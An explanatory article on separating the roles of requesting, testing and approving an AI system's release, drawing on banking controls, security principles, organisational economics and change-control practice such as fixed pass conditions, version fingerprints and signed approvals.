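# Separation of duties in AI release approval: why the party requesting a release should not be able to grant it

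## Request, evidence and approval as three roles

Separation of duties is the rule that no one person may carry out all the steps of a sensitive task. Accountants and banks have long applied it to money, so the clerk who prepares a payment cannot also approve it. In AI, the rule applies when a developer releases a system to users. One person requests the release, another tests the system and reports whether it meets the conditions, and a third decides whether to grant the request. The most important requirement is that the person who requests the release cannot also grant it.

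### Origins in banking and computer security

Banks call the everyday form of the rule maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle. One employee, the maker, enters a transaction, such as a $40,000 transfer to a supplier, and it goes through only after a second employee, the checker, confirms it. A typing error gets through only if the checker also misses it, and a theft by the maker succeeds only if the checker is careless or complicit. Requiring two signatures on a cheque is an older version of the same rule.

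In *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), a consultation draft, the Basle Committee, an international committee of bank supervisors, told senior managers not to give staff conflicting responsibilities. The committee had studied recent problem banks and concluded that a lack of segregation of duties had played a major role in their large losses. A study of problem banks cannot show how many other banks had the same gap and came to no harm, so the finding is a reason for caution but does not measure how well the rule works.

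Computer scientists came to a similar idea while working on how to protect shared machines. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles, including "separation of privilege". They argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because two people or organisations can each keep a key, so one careless, deceived or dishonest keyholder cannot open it alone. They credited R. Needham with making this point in 1973. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people each give the correct command. They did not treat the eight principles as absolute rules, but as warnings that a design that breaks one should be reviewed carefully.

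Separation of duties assigns different steps of one task to different people, whereas dual control requires two people to perform the same act together, such as turning two keys. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Control and Mitigation* (2018) names the two separately and requires banks to have both. Release approval is mainly a case of separation of duties, a banking practice that David Clark and David Wilson turned into a formal model for computer systems.

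### What counts as a release

A release makes an AI system, or a change to one, available to users, who may be the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff. Launching a new model is a release, and so is updating an existing one, even if the product keeps its name and few users notice. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, is also a release, because one edited sentence can alter the system's behaviour for every user at once, without retraining. Loosening a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, is a release too, because it gives users access to behaviour that the model may already have been capable of.

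Wider access is easier to overlook because the system itself stays the same. For example, access may expand from fifty testers to all customers, or a model that could only chat may gain the ability to send email. Internal deployment is a release only to the developer's own staff or automated systems, but those staff and systems still begin to rely on it.

Bank regulators already reason this way about the statistical models that banks use. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued in April 2026, advises banks that extend a model beyond its original application to consider fresh analysis of the new use and to review the existing controls. It adds that a sound model can still carry high risk if people misapply it. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI and is not binding even on banks, but its reasoning does not depend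 on the kind of model. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly wanted a system to check every access for authority, and they distrusted designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. By the same logic, approval of one version of a model does not cover a later version.

A developer may edit a system prompt several times a week, which is too often for three people to review every minor change at length. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies address the equivalent problem in banks by matching the rigour of testing to the importance of the model. Similarly, a small prompt edit can have a ten-minute test and a one-line approval, which someone other than the requester can still give.

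### What each role contributes and stands to gain

At a hypothetical company that runs a chat assistant, the product lead wants a model update out by Friday because a large customer begins a trial on Monday. The evaluation lead tests the update, and the release officer decides whether it goes out. One condition for release is that the model complies with at most 5 of 1,000 test requests for dangerous help. On Wednesday evening, the evaluation lead counts 7. Three of the seven are arguable, because a strict reader would call the answers dangerous and a lenient one would call them vague.

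The product lead is the requester, the person or team that asks for a release and gains if it goes ahead. Requesters explain what the update does for users, what has changed since the last version and what harm a delay would do. They usually know these things better than anyone else in the company. They also get most of the reward, in credit, in targets met and perhaps in a bonus, while the harm from a bad release falls largely on other people and often later. This matters even if the product lead is honest, because anyone who badly wants a Friday release will find it easy to read three arguable answers as vague ones.

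The evaluation lead is the evidence provider, who tests the system and reports whether it meets the conditions for release. Here, the lead supplies the 7 and a fair description of the three doubtful cases. Ideally, an evidence provider gains the same from either answer. In practice, evidence providers have some stake because they want colleagues to think them quick and helpful and want the tests they designed to look sound, but the evaluation lead has no customer waiting on Monday.

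The release officer is the approver, who decides whether to allow the release. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies observe that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and somebody has to accept that risk and answer for it. Approvers are biased too, because a release officer who is blamed for every bad release and gets little credit for good ones has reason to refuse too often. The requester's advocacy is useful because it helps counter that bias.

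The officer can also ask for more evidence or approve a limited release. Fresh graders could review the three arguable answers on Thursday, or the update could go only to the one customer, under closer monitoring. Similarly, when an urgent business need forces a bank to use a model before validation is complete, the bank regulators suggest limiting its use or monitoring its performance more closely.

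### Five ways to share three roles

Three roles can fall to three people, to two or to one, which makes five arrangements.

| Who does what | Check that disappears | What happens to the update |
|---|---|---|
| Three different people | None | The release officer sees a 7 and decides |
| Requester also tests; another person approves | Independent measurement | The product lead counts the arguable answers as harmless and reports a 4 |
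| Tester also approves; another person requests | A second reader of the evidence | The evaluation lead trusts the test set, and nobody asks what it leaves out |
| Requester also approves; another person tests | The power to refuse | The 7 goes on file and the update goes out on Friday |
| One person does all three | All of them | The product lead ships on Friday, with a 4 on file or nothing at all |

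When the requester also runs the tests, the approver decides using evidence that the requester produced. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, relays the same criticism of corporate risk departments, which may not realise that they see only what the business side chooses to show them. Product teams should test their own work, and the bank regulators expect model developers to do so, but a problem arises when the approver has no other evidence.

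Combining the tester and approver roles raises the least concern about motive, since neither role depends on a Friday release, but it reduces scrutiny. A release officer who did not write the tests might ask why all 1,000 requests are in English, while the evaluation lead who wrote them probably would not.

Self-approval, in which the requester also approves the release, leaves honest evidence in place but lets everyone ignore it. An investigator can later find the true test result in the file, whereas the file itself is wrong when the requester does the testing. Self-approval is still more dangerous than letting the requester test, because a suspicious release officer can demand a retest, but nobody can refuse a product lead who has the power to approve. An accurate record does little to make up for a bad release that is hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights for anyone to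 download.

A company of four people may have to combine roles. It then needs a compensating control, which is a substitute safeguard such as a later review by an outsider. Full separation has a weakness too. One criticism Schuett collects is that nobody is really in charge when several people share responsibility. A release officer may approve an update with little scrutiny, assuming that the evaluation lead would have raised any problem.

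Security standards often include a further duty, executing the change. According to *What is Control 5.3 Segregation of Duties?*, a guide by the software vendor ISMS.online, the international standard ISO/IEC 27002:2022 lists initiating, approving and executing a change among the activities to keep apart. Execution matters because a product lead who can push the update to the servers alone can bypass the release officer.

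### Second opinions, advisory reviews and vetoes

Some familiar practices resemble separation of duties but can leave the requester in charge. The loosest is the second opinion. On Thursday the product lead shows the seven answers to a colleague, who thinks they look fine. The product lead chose the colleague and what to show, and could have ignored the reply. Separation of duties also doesn't guarantee a second opinion. If three people each do their own step, nobody repeats anyone else's work, and a miscount by the evaluation lead may still be uncorrected on Friday.

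An advisory review is one whose conclusion the approver may reject. The evaluation lead's report is normally advisory, which is fine as long as the approver is the release officer, whose job is to weigh it. If the product lead were the approver, the same report would become a formality.

A veto is the power to stop a release that others want. It differs from approval in what happens when nobody acts. If the update needs the release officer's approval and the officer is ill, it waits. If the only check is a veto held by the company's head of security, the update goes out when the head of security is ill. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for the first pattern, which they called fail-safe defaults, where access is refused unless permission is given. A faulty permission mechanism tends to refuse access, which people notice quickly, while a faulty exclusion mechanism tends to allow it, which may go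 unnoticed in normal use. The product lead will chase a missing approval, but nobody has the same reason to chase a missing veto.

AI developers combine these devices in different ways and under different names, so job titles are a poor guide to who approves a release. A better test is who can make the release happen over an objection. For example, a chief executive who can override the release officer, and regularly does, is the approver.

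### When two people count as one

Two people are not independent if one sets the other's pay, targets or tenure. If the product lead writes the evaluation lead's annual review, an unfavorable evaluation result may cost the evaluation lead part of a bonus. If the evaluation lead's goal for the year is to support launches on schedule, the evaluation lead shares the product lead's deadline, even if nobody applies pressure. A release officer whom the product lead can replace next month will consider that risk when deciding whether to approve a release. Self-approval therefore includes approval by someone whom the requester directs.

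This kind of dependence defeats the rule more easily than conspiracy does. The US standards agency NIST, as quoted in CSF Tools' *Separation of Duties*, says the rule aims to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". Collusion is risky because each party has to approach the other and trust the answer. A manager whose subordinate is the checker avoids that risk because the manager doesn't have to propose anything.

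Large organisations often describe the separation between the business and those who check it with the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line runs the activity and owns its risks. The second line provides expertise, monitors and challenges. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of both and answers to the board. In the invented company, the product lead sits in the first line and the evaluation lead most naturally in the second. The release officer also belongs to management, because approving a release is a management decision, and internal auditors don't make those. The IIA's *Statements of Position* says that a revised text of July 2026 replaces the earlier paper. The revision keeps this restriction. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, describes a third line that gives assurance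 and advice but has no decision-making authority. An auditor therefore checks whether the company followed its release procedure last quarter, but takes no part in Friday's decision. The governance writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, objects that the new definition of the second line is so wide that even senior management arguably fits it, and he doubts that the model changes any board's decisions. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, and in 2022 neither the big technology companies nor the AI research labs appeared to have adopted it.

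Under the 2020 version of the IIA's model, the board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves and funds the audit plan, and meets the auditor without managers present. Auditors also decline to give assurance on work they are responsible for or recently were. A developer could adopt both safeguards for its release officer, so that the board controls the appointment and the officer does not rule on a product they recently ran. The evaluation lead is harder to protect. The IIA concedes that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines.

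Independence also does little for a checker who lacks expertise or influence. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to bring about change. They identify misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as a conflict to manage, but hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. An evaluation lead with a fully independent reporting line may still write 1,000 test requests that miss the danger.

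## Theory: what separating the roles can and cannot achieve

Separation of duties addresses the failures that arise when one person requests a release, tests it and decides whether to approve it. Suppose the product lead at the invented company holds all three roles for Friday's update. Six things can then go wrong, and only one of them requires the product lead to be dishonest.

### Six failures when one person holds every role

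| Failure | What the product lead does | Needs dishonesty? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests chosen to pass | Relies on the test set that the update does best on | No |
| Threshold moved after the result | Counts 7, then decides that 10 was always the sensible limit | No |
| Scope narrowed | Tests the chat replies and leaves out the new email tool | No |
| Dissent left unrecorded | Hears an engineer's worry, considers it answered and writes nothing down | No |
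| Known fault concealed | Knows that the update leaks customers' addresses and omits it | Yes |
| Deadline decides | Cuts three days of testing to one because the trial starts on Monday | No |

Relying on the tests an update passed rarely feels like cheating to a product lead, who may sincerely think that the tests it failed were badly designed. Suppose a fair test set catches a bad update 80% of the time. If the product lead runs three independent sets and relies on the most favourable one, a bad update has a 49% chance of getting through, because the chance that all three sets catch it is only 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

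There can also be a reasonable argument for moving a threshold. An update whose true rate of dangerous answers is 5 in 1,000 will produce 7 or more in about a quarter of test runs by chance alone, so a 7 does not prove that the update breaks the limit. But an update with a true rate of 9 in 1,000 will also produce 5 or fewer about one time in nine, and a product lead who counts a 4 has no incentive to ask whether it was luck. Someone who questions only the unwelcome results therefore applies a looser limit than the written one.

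Narrowed scope and unrecorded dissent are harder to spot because they leave no record. If nobody tests the email tool, the file contains a clean result for chat and no mention of the missing test. If an engineer mentions on Thursday that the model behaves oddly in long conversations, a product lead who considers the point settled sees no need to write it down. With separate roles, the engineer has someone else to tell, and the release officer can ask what the tests left out. When building the update takes two days longer than planned, the deadline leaves two days less for testing, and testing shrinks to one day without anyone deciding that one day is enough.

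Concealing a known fault takes intent, and separation works against it as it does in a bank, by forcing the culprit to find an accomplice. The people who cause the other five failures do not think they are doing anything wrong, so screening out dishonest staff or threatening punishment would do little to prevent them. Separation helps with these failures by giving the decision to someone with less to gain from a pass, because a personal stake biases judgement. Experiments have measured this bias in both people and AI models.

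Separating the roles does not by itself prevent a threshold from being changed. A release officer can also raise the limit from 5 on Wednesday to 10 on Friday, although two colleagues will remember the earlier limit. Even a company too small to separate the roles gets some protection against moved thresholds and tests chosen to favor release if it writes down the limit and the list of tests before anyone sees a result.

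### Clark and Wilson's integrity model

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney gave the rule its best-known formal treatment in a 1987 paper comparing military and commercial data security. Military computer security concentrated on keeping secrets from people without clearance. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses usually care more about preventing false records, and that bookkeepers had long known how to prevent them. That October, two professional societies and two US government bodies sponsored a workshop in response to the paper, which NIST covered in its *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

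Clark and Wilson took two defences from bookkeeping. The first, the well-formed transaction, lets users change important data only through procedures that keep the records consistent, much as a bookkeeper enters every sum in two accounts so that an error shows up as a mismatch. Under the second, separation of duty, one employee authorises a purchase, another records that the goods arrived, another records the invoice and another authorises the payment. An employee who did all four could pay for goods that never arrived while keeping the books balanced.

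Their reasoning covers honest error as well as theft. A computer can check that its records agree with each other, but not that they match the stock in the warehouse. If different people make entries that should agree, and they do, that is some evidence that the records are accurate. The same is true of a release file. If the product lead writes both the request and the test result, the two will agree regardless of what the update does.

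The rule gives less assurance for AI than for warehouse purchases. Anyone can count boxes, but two competent people can disagree about whether an answer is dangerous, or whether 1,000 test requests cover the dangers that matter. A consistent release file is therefore weaker evidence about an AI system than a matching order, delivery note and invoice are about a purchase.

In the model, the system keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data. Someone has to certify that the list respects the separation of duties. Only the people who certify a procedure may change its entries on the list, and they may not run that procedure themselves. For a release, the protected data would be the version of the assistant that users reach, and the procedures would include requesting, approving and deploying. The restriction on changing the list is easy to overlook, but without it a product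 lead who cannot approve releases could add themselves to the list of approvers.

### Fixed roles and the per-release rule

The rule that requester and approver must differ comes in a static and a dynamic form. In the static form, people who may request releases may not approve any release. In the dynamic form, a person may do both, but not for the same release. For example, a product lead could approve a colleague's update and later request one of their own, as long as somebody else approves it.

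An auditor can check the static form by comparing the list of requesters with the list of approvers, but this form requires people who approve releases and never request any, whom a company of four can hardly spare. The dynamic form needs only two people, but it lets them trade favours. If Ana approves Ben's update on Tuesday and Ben approves hers on Friday, both have obeyed the rule, and both had a reason to be lenient. Approvers under the static form cannot trade approvals like this because they have no releases of their own.

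Fixed roles leave a gap when people change jobs. A product lead who files a request on Wednesday and moves to the release office on Thursday could approve that request on Friday without ever holding both roles at once. A company with fixed roles therefore still needs the per-release check.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes the dynamic form of separation of duties for a store of documents that AI agents rely on, including company policies and prompt templates. The author of a draft may not publish it, even if that person holds the reviewer role. The software enforces the rule when the document's status changes, not in the user interface, so a tampered client program cannot bypass it. The rule is off by default, which lets one person write and publish in a single step. Sulpovar works for a software company, PromptOwl, and the paper's two experiments concern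 outdated documents and repeatable searches, so the paper offers an example of the rule in code but no evidence that it prevents bad approvals. The system relies on other safeguards against reviewers who approve misinformation and impostors who act under someone else's name.

Software that compares the requester's name with the approver's also cannot detect self-approval through a subordinate unless it has an up-to-date record of who manages whom. Even with that record, it will let a friend of the requester approve the release.

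### What a second reviewer adds

These rules guarantee that a second person decides, but not that the second decision does more good than harm. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied how the arrangement of fallible decision makers affects how often an organisation accepts bad projects and rejects good ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In what they call a polyarchy, several people can each accept a project on their own, so one may accept a project that another has rejected. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects than polyarchies but reject more good ones.

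Suppose that one in ten proposed releases is bad, and that a reviewer passes 90% of good releases and 20% of bad ones. Two independent reviewers in series pass 81% of the good ones (0.9 × 0.9) and 4% of the bad ones (0.2 × 0.2). With 10,000 proposals, of which 9,000 are good and 1,000 bad, different arrangements give these results:

| Arrangement | Bad releases that pass | Good releases wrongly held |
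|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 | 900 |
| Two in series, independent | 40 | 1,710 |
| Two in series, second copies the first half the time | 120 | 1,305 |
| Two in series, second always copies the first | 200 | 900 |
| Either of two may approve | 360 | 90 |
| Two votes out of three | 104 | 252 |

An independent second reviewer stops 160 bad releases and holds up 810 more good ones, or about five good releases for each bad one. Leaving aside the reviewer's own time, adding the reviewer is worthwhile if a bad release does more than about five times as much harm as wrongly holding a good one. The harm from wrongly holding a release is mostly delay, which researchers have measured for ordinary software. A bad correction to a spelling mistake in a system prompt probably does less than five times as much harm as a delayed one. For a model whose weights nobody can recall after publication, the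 ratio could be in the thousands.

Each extra reviewer holds up more good releases for every bad one stopped. A third reviewer would stop only 32 more bad releases and hold up 729 more good ones, so adding one is worthwhile only if a bad release does at least about 23 times as much harm as holding up a good one. This is because each reviewer leaves fewer bad releases for the next to find, while the next still rejects one good release in ten. Reviewers also have fewer bad releases to find if requesters propose fewer to begin with. If only one proposal in 100 is bad, even the second reviewer is worthwhile only if that ratio of harms is at least about 56.

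*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees and the cost of reviews to the comparison. With the figures above, a committee of three that releases on two votes makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer. It also outperforms two reviewers in series, unless a bad release does more than about 23 times as much harm as holding back a good one. But the committee needs three independent reviews of every proposal, and independence is difficult to arrange in a meeting where everyone hears the first speaker.

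Independence matters just as much for reviews in series. Suppose the second reviewer copies the first half the time and judges independently the other half. A bad release then passes with probability 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is 12%. The second reviewer now stops 80 bad releases instead of 160, and holds up 405 more good ones instead of 810. Both numbers halve, so the break-even ratio is still about five, but the second reviewer provides half the benefit for the same salary.

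Self-approval is complete copying, because the product lead already judged the update fit for release when requesting it and repeats that judgment on the approval form. A fifth of bad releases still pass, so the approval step has no benefit.

Two reviewers can make the same mistake without speaking to each other. If both rely on the evaluation lead's report, and the 1,000 test requests don't reveal a danger, both will probably miss it. A company can also accidentally turn a hierarchy into a polyarchy by letting the product lead ask another release officer when one refuses. In that case, 36% of bad releases pass, nearly twice as many as with a single officer.

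To use this calculation, a developer would need to know its own pass rates. It would learn them slowly, because it would rarely find out whether a release it withheld would have done harm.

### Why one investigator searches badly for both sides

The calculation takes the reviewers' evidence for granted, but someone has to look for it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why courts and governments often have partisans gather information instead of a single impartial investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises the argument. An employer often has to reward investigators according to the decision that follows, because decisions are easier to verify than information. It is then hard to get one investigator to look for both the pros and the cons, because conflicting evidence cancels out and leads to the same decision as no evidence.

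Suppose fifty testers already have the update. The company will release it to everyone if it has only evidence of benefit, and withdraw it if it has only evidence of harm. If it has both or neither, the trial continues. A single investigator earns a bonus if the company releases or withdraws the update, and nothing if the trial continues. Searching for benefits and searching for harms each take effort and have a 60% chance of finding evidence. An investigator who looks only for benefits earns the bonus 60% of the time. One who looks for both earns it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, of the time. The second search therefore takes more effort and makes the bonus less likely.

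If a search succeeds with probability x and the bonus is w, the second search changes the expected bonus by x(1 − 2x)w. This is negative whenever x is above one half, so a bigger bonus does not encourage the second search.

Using two investigators solves the problem. One looks for benefits, the other looks for harms, and each earns a bonus only if the decision favors their side. That happens when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. A bonus slightly over four times the cost of a search is enough to keep both searching.

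The product lead can argue for release while the evaluation lead looks for evidence of harm. The product lead's enthusiasm does no harm as long as somebody else decides. If the product lead decides, evidence of harm may no longer change the outcome, and an evaluation lead whose reward depends on the outcome then has no reason to look for it. Self-approval can therefore reduce the evidence collected as well as distort the decision.

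The argument is weaker where a company can judge evidence directly. If managers can recognise a thorough test and pay for it, one impartial investigator will look for evidence of both harm and safety. Many evaluators also care what their peers think of their work, whatever the company decides. Advocacy has a drawback too, because someone whose job is to find harm has no incentive to report evidence that the update is safe. The evaluation lead should therefore have to file every result, including the reassuring ones.

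Beniers and colleagues also ask why the two sides often search in turn. In most European countries, spending ministries first make the case for their budgets, and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. If both sides search at once and one finds strong evidence early, the other can no longer win and loses interest. The employer can keep the losing side at work only by paying for a draw, which sometimes rewards people who did nothing. If the sides take turns, the employer can set the later searcher's reward based on what the earlier one found. But taking turns makes the decision slower or the search less complete.

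Release procedures mostly follow this order already, with the request first and the challenge afterwards. When the default is not to release, this order also saves work, because nobody has to search for an update's dangers if its requester cannot make a case for releasing it.

### Collusion between the checker and the checked

An evaluation lead who finds a fault may still keep quiet about it. Tirole modelled this problem in 1986. In his model, a principal, such as a company's owner, hires a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of something the agent wants to hide, and can suppress the proof but cannot fake it. Because the agent will pay the supervisor to keep quiet, the owner has to make reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent would pay.

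Suppose Friday's release is worth $20,000 to the product lead, in bonus and reputation. Colleagues usually trade favours rather than money, and some of the value is lost in the exchange, so perhaps the product lead can offer the evaluation lead the equivalent of $10,000. Reporting the fault must then be worth at least $10,000 to the evaluation lead. The product lead's support for a promotion might be enough to keep the evaluation lead quiet.

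Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish two kinds of deal between a supervisor and an agent. In the standard kind, the supervisor finds something and agrees to misreport it. In the other, the agent pays the supervisor in advance not to look. An investigator will find the second kind harder to detect because the file contains no false statement. For example, an evaluation lead who agrees to skip the tests of long conversations has no results from those tests to hide.

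Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal need not guard against deals in which the supervisor agrees not to look, provided that supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Automated tests that run on every update come close to this condition. But an unfamiliar danger may take weeks of expert work to investigate, and afterwards a search that found nothing is hard to distinguish from one that the evaluation lead quietly cut short.

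Clark and Wilson accepted that collusion defeats separation of duties. They suggested choosing at random who performs an operation, so that planned collusion would work only by chance. An AI developer with several release officers could assign them to requests at random, which would also stop a product lead from picking the most lenient officer.

Tirole and the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont developed another remedy, which is to give the supervisor less discretion so that others gain less by winning the supervisor over. A release officer who must apply a limit of 5 bad answers in 1,000 has less to offer the product lead than one who may weigh everything. But a strict limit also constrains a good officer, who would have to hold back an update with six borderline answers and pass one with four appalling ones.

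### Whether shared responsibility becomes nobody's

Dividing a task among several people can make each of them less careful. Schuett reported the complaint that nobody is really in charge under such arrangements, and the political scientist Scott Sagan developed a version of it in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article on guarding nuclear facilities. He described three ways extra safeguards can backfire. First, safeguards that look independent can fail together, or an added one can itself cause the failure. Second, people may do less when they know that someone else is also on guard. Third, an organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

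The two-reviewer figures show roughly how strong these effects would have to be to cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If each reviewer counts on the other and passes 45% of bad releases instead of 20%, about 20% get past both, as many as would get past one careful reviewer. This seems possible, since reviewers could slip that far just by skimming. Greater risk-taking would have to be more extreme, with the share of bad proposals rising from a tenth to half before two careful reviewers let through as many bad releases as one did before.

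Sagan also worried that each extra guard is another chance to hire a thief. This concern is less serious when every approver must agree, because an additional approver can block a release but cannot make one happen alone. It is a real concern where any one of several people can approve.

The moral side of the objection goes back to the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who wrote in 1980 that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. He called this "the problem of many hands". Thompson argued for judging each official by what that person contributed, and by whether they did so knowingly and freely, instead of blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. On this view, a person's responsibility does not shrink just because more people take part.

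Separate roles make Thompson's kind of judgement easier if each person is responsible for something different. The product lead is responsible for the description of the update, the evaluation lead for the count of 7, and the release officer for accepting the residual risk. If all three sign a page headed "reviewed and agreed", it is much harder to say what any of them got wrong. The objection is therefore strong against identical sign-offs and against committees in which no named person approves the release. It is weaker against separation of duties in general, although people with clearly defined jobs can still rely on each other to catch mistakes.

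Self-approval makes it clear whom to blame if a release causes harm. But that person also wrote the file an investigator would need, and the blame comes too late to prevent the harm.

### The approver who knows less

The product lead will always know the update better than the release officer, which is probably the best argument for letting the product lead decide. A less informed approver is worse at telling good releases from bad ones. Suppose the second reviewer still passes 90% of good releases but now passes 60% of bad ones. This reviewer stops only 80 of the 200 bad releases they receive and still holds up 810 good ones, so the break-even ratio rises from five to ten. A reviewer who cannot tell the difference, and rejects a tenth of everything, stops 20 bad releases and holds up the same 810 good ones, so the ratio rises to about 40.

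But knowledge helps other people only if the person who has it acts in their interest. Suppose an update would bring $1 million in benefits to the company and its users, but might cause $20 million in harm. It is worth releasing only if the chance of harm is below 5%. The product lead would receive $20,000 of the benefit and bear $20,000 of the harm. A purely self-interested product lead would therefore release the update unless the harm was certain, even knowing that the true chance was 30%. A release officer who could only estimate the chance at between 10% and 50% would be right to refuse, because that whole range is above 5%.

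Few product leads are that selfish, and where their interests are close to everyone else's, their better knowledge could well outweigh their bias. The choice depends on how far interests diverge as well as on who knows more. This divergence also affects how much the approver can learn from the requester. Beniers and colleagues cite a 1982 result by Crawford and Sobel, who showed that communication improves as two parties' preferences come closer together. A release officer can therefore expect to learn least from product leads whose interests differ most from the users', so a separate evidence provider is especially valuable in those cases.

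The release officer can also learn from what a request leaves out. Beniers and colleagues describe a 1986 study in which Milgrom and Roberts considered interested parties who can conceal information but cannot falsify it. A decision maker who understands their motives draws conclusions from what they omit. If a request covers chat but not the email tool, the officer assumes that the email results were bad or that nobody ran the tests, so a product lead with good results has a strong reason to show them. A decision maker who does not make such inferences can still benefit from hearing parties with opposing interests, because one is likely to supply what the other left out.

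A release officer who has never heard of a danger will not notice that the tests for it are missing. Most of the people who would notice work on the product, or did until recently, so a company may have to give up some independence to get an approver who understands the file. One compromise is to appoint someone from another product's team, who understands the technology and has no stake in this release.

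## Technical practice: how change control keeps the roles apart

Change control is an organisation's procedure for proposing, testing, approving, applying and recording changes to a running system. Software companies use it largely to avoid outages. It also suits separation of duties, because every step has an owner and software can check that the owners differ. At the invented company, a complete procedure for the update would take most of the week.

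| Step | Who may act | What goes on file |
|---|---|---|
| Request, Monday | Product lead | Purpose, changes since the last version, intended users, reason for the date |
| Pass conditions, Tuesday morning | Evaluation lead drafts, release officer signs | Tests, limits and grading rule, dated before any result |
| Freeze, Tuesday noon | Build system | Fingerprint of the exact version |
| Tests, Wednesday and Thursday | Evaluation lead | Every run and result, including repeats |
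| Decision, Friday | Release officer | Reasons, conditions, expiry date, fingerprint |
| Deployment, Friday | Deployment system | Version, time, users reached, approval relied on |
| Later review, two weeks on | Internal auditor | Whether the live version matched the approval, and what went wrong |

### From the request to the decision

The product lead's request has to mention that the update can send email, because the evaluation lead chooses tests to match the stated scope. If the request said only "improves replies," that would be true, but the evaluation lead wouldn't know to test the email feature. The evaluation lead can also check for undeclared tools by comparing the request with the list of changed files.

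On Tuesday morning, before anyone has a result, the evaluation lead drafts the pass conditions and the release officer signs them. The product lead may comment but does not sign. With 5 or fewer dangerous answers in 1,000, the update may go to everyone. With 6 to 10, it may go to one customer, for at most 200 users and 14 days. With more than 10, nobody gets it. If a grader finds an answer debatable, two people outside the product team read it, and it counts as dangerous unless both consider it harmless. The limited-release option has to be in writing by Tuesday, because adding it on Friday would be a milder way of moving the threshold.

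At noon the engineers stop editing, and the evaluation lead tests the frozen copy away from the live service, so no test email reaches a real customer. Wednesday's count is 7. On Thursday the two outside readers clear one of the three arguable answers, which leaves 6. The evaluation lead files both numbers, all seven answers, the readers' notes and a list of untested cases, such as very long conversations. On Friday the release officer approves the limited release. The large customer's trial begins on Monday as planned, and everyone else keeps the old version.

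Suppose an engineer had corrected a clumsy sentence in the system prompt on Thursday afternoon. Wednesday's results would then apply to a different version from the one about to be released. The company could save the correction for the next update, as it can with most corrections of this kind, or freeze a new version and test again. Repeating 1,000 automated requests may take only an hour, but the new answers can be arguable too, and the outside readers would have to come back.

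### Tying the approval to one exact version

If an approval refers only to "the new update", people can dispute which update the release officer meant. Including a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, identifies the exact file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, which is always the same for the same file. Changing even one comma in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

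For an AI system, the fingerprint needs to cover the system prompt, the filters and the tool permissions as well as the model's weights, because they all shape what users get. The build system can take a fingerprint of each part, write them all in a list and take a fingerprint of the list, so that changing any part changes the final fingerprint. But if the assistant searches the web, or passes some questions to another company's model, its behaviour can change while every file stays the same. The approval should name such outside services, and someone should rerun a few tests each week to catch changes in them.

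The rules in SLSA's *Source* tie approval to an exact version of the code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of graded requirements for protecting software from tampering. At its highest level for source code, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected version. Their approval covers only the final text, so any edits made during the review must also be reviewed. It also applies to only one destination, so the code generally needs a new review before it moves elsewhere. SLSA (2025) released these source rules for public comment in November 2025, so organisations have had little time to learn how well they work.

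The release officer can record the decision in a form that software can check, by using a private cryptographic key to sign a short statement containing the fingerprint, the permitted users and the expiry date. Before installing anything, the deployment system verifies the signature and calculates the fingerprint of the files. It stops if the signature is invalid or the fingerprint differs from the one in the statement. The engineer's Thursday correction would fail this check even if everyone had forgotten about it.

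### Keeping the product team away from the live servers

Programmers usually propose changes through a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main version. Code-hosting services let a company require one or more approvals for each pull request, and the author's own approval doesn't count. But if Ana opens a pull request and Ben adds a line to it and then approves it, Ben may be the only person who has read that line. To prevent this, the company can turn on a setting that requires approval from someone other than the person who made the latest edit.

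These settings protect only the company's code repository. The product lead's engineers can still bypass review if they can log in to the live servers or edit the system prompt directly through a control panel. An unreviewed edit can then reach every user within minutes, as happened with xAI's Grok chatbot in 2025. The company therefore needs separate deployment credentials. The deployment system holds the only routine password for the live servers, and product engineers have none.

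*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) describes a similar division for AI agents. One layer of software proposes an action, another decides, another issues the authorisation, and a checkpoint verifies it before anything happens. Goujon, an engineer at IBM, presents the design as a concept and reports no measurements, and states that its central guarantee holds only if every route to action has a working checkpoint, the keys stay safe, and the action taken is identical to the one the checkpoint verified.

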